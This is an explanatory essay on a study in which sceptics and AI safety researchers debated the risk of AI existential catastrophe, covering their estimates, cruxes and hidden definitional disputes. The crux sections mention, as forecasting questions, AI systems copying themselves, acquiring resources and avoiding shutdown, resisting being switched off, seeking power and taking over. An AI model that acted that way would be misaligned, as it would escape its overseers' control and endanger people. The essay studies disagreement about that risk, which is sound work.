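People are more likely to notice that they mean different things when they can question each other. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It followed the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, in which experts had rated the risk from AI much higher than skilled forecasters did. Scott Alexander had suggested that many of the tournament's participants hadn't really encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months wasn't long enough to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions.

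*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a March 2024 paper by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of debate between 11 sceptics and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and two experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Participants argued on a private forum and had a video call with an opponent every two weeks, usually with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

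Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. This definition is narrower than the usual one because it leaves out a future in which billions of people live permanently under the control of machines.

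| Median estimate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

Even the small change on the concerned side had little to do with the sceptics. Six of its members lowered their estimates. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six cited the growing political response to AI. Another had shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that would still be bad but wouldn't meet the study's definition of catastrophe.

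Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the two groups stayed so far apart. At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the lists largely matched. Both groups listed the difficulty of killing everyone among the best arguments for a low risk, and the difficulty of alignment among the best for a high one. However, the sceptics were much more likely to name precaution against unlikely but extreme dangers as a leading argument for concern. Most of the concerned participants thought the danger was likely enough to justify concern without that argument.

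A matching list is only modest evidence of understanding, since someone can repeat "alignment is hard" without knowing why people believe it. Some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and the researchers didn't ask everyone about this directly. But if ignorance of the arguments were the main cause of the gap, as Alexander had suggested, the gap should have narrowed more after 80 hours.

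### What would change their minds

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that people could check by 2030. For each of the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely existential catastrophe would be if that event happened.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. If it happened, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%, while the median concerned participant's would stay at 25%. If it didn't happen, the concerned participant's estimate would fall to about 23%. The researchers calculated that learning the answer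 would reduce the expected gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points (about 5%).

The sceptics' low starting point partly explains why the reduction is so small. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1% or higher, because that alone would raise their present estimate above 0.1%. The events also had to happen by 2030, which leaves another 70 years for things to go wrong.

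But the groups also cared about different evidence. If alignment researchers found a theoretical solution accepted by most people who had thought carefully about it, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 2%, while the median sceptic's would stay at 0.1%. The sceptics paid more attention to new lethal technologies and to AI systems actually seeking power. For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and five named alignment researchers for the concerned participants. Some popular topics had no effect on the median member of either group, including whether AI would raise American economic growth to 4% a year and whether the government would require testing before companies release their models.

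The groups remained far apart when the researchers used a broader definition of catastrophe, which suggests that the definition was not the source of their disagreement. Asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the sceptics gave a median estimate of 1%, ten times their estimate for an existential catastrophe. The other group's median was 32%.

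A longer period made much more difference. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being, the concerned median was 40% and the sceptical median 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) called this one of the most thought-provoking results. Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. But the concerned participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics not until 2450.

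An audience that heard only "0.1%" would get a misleading impression of these sceptics. Several of them considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". But both groups had answered the same question about 2100, and the sceptics' median was less than a hundredth of the other group's. The groups had real disagreements about the world. The sceptics expected society to respond better to dangerous AI, thought it would be harder for an AI to kill everyone, and doubted that many systems would develop goals that led to extinction.

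The two sides also disagreed about evidence. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived. Each side could describe the other's starting point and still find it unconvincing, so this disagreement was not a misunderstanding, and a single new fact is unlikely to settle it.

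A peer-reviewed version of the study appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025). Koçak and colleagues cite it to support their finding that people in the debate disagree more about causes and forecasts than about values. It gives weaker support to their low figure for definitions, because the institute's researchers had defined the outcome before anyone started to argue.

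### Definitions hidden in causal claims

The two studies may show that definitions matter little, since most of people's disagreement remains when they agree on what the terms mean and take the time to learn each other's arguments. But Koçak and colleagues may have found few disputes about definitions because people often don't state the definitions they use. Across all topics, the guests left 39.7% of their definitional premises unstated, compared with about 5% of their forecasts.

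Suppose Ana tells an interviewer that a smarter system will seek power, and Ben tells a different interviewer that it won't. Ana uses "smarter" to mean better at reaching goals in many situations, and "seek power" to mean that the system will tend to keep its options open. Ben means that a system which knows more will not start to crave authority. A model comparing the two interviews labels this a causal disagreement because one person asserts a causal claim and the other denies it, even though each could accept what the other means.

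The models added unstated premises only where a speaker's own argument needed them to make sense. Ana's and Ben's arguments each make sense on their own. The conflict in meaning appears only when someone compares the two, so nothing in either interview would prompt a model to supply the missing definitions.

The paper's own list of causal arguments contains a likely example. Four speakers argue that genuine intelligence involves weighing many goals, so a truly superintelligent AI would not pursue a single catastrophic one. If "genuine" intelligence includes wisdom by definition, an AI that outwitted everyone to make paperclips would not count as genuinely intelligent, but it would be just as dangerous. The speakers may instead mean that learning to plan well causes a system to care about more than one thing. The summary of their argument doesn't show which they mean.

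Unstated definitions also caused problems in the adversarial collaboration. One question was whether researchers would publish at least four examples of AI systems developing the subgoals that instrumental convergence predicts. The median concerned participant gave this a 65% chance and the median sceptic 14%, but the answer would not have changed the median view of existential risk in either group. One participant called the forecast "essentially meaningless" because it depended so much on who decided what counted. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a similar problem with questions such as whether an AI will resist being switched off. A concerned participant may picture a system defying a government, while a sceptic pictures harmless behaviour that technically meets the description.

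A large share of the disagreement could be hidden misunderstanding. If a quarter of the causal roots in the podcast study were really about definitions, the definitional share would rise from 4% to 14%, and if half were, it would rise to 24%. Even then, most of the roots would be about something else. The adversarial collaboration also makes it unlikely that hidden definitions explain most of the gap between well-informed people. They may explain more of the disagreement in onstage debates, where people have minutes instead of weeks and haven't agreed on the terms.

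Researchers could estimate how many of the causal disagreements are merely verbal by applying Chalmers's test to a sample of them. They would ask both speakers to restate their claims without the contested words, then ask judges who hadn't seen the originals whether the new claims contradict each other. If nearly all the pairs still did, definitions would matter as little as the 4% suggests, but if a third no longer did, many of the causal disagreements would be verbal.

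The researchers would need a comparison group, because people tend to add qualifications whenever they restate a claim, and qualified claims contradict each other less often. A second group of speakers could restate their claims at the same length but keep the contested words. The effect of those words would be the difference between the two groups. The speakers would also have to rewrite their own claims, because a language model would have to guess what they meant.
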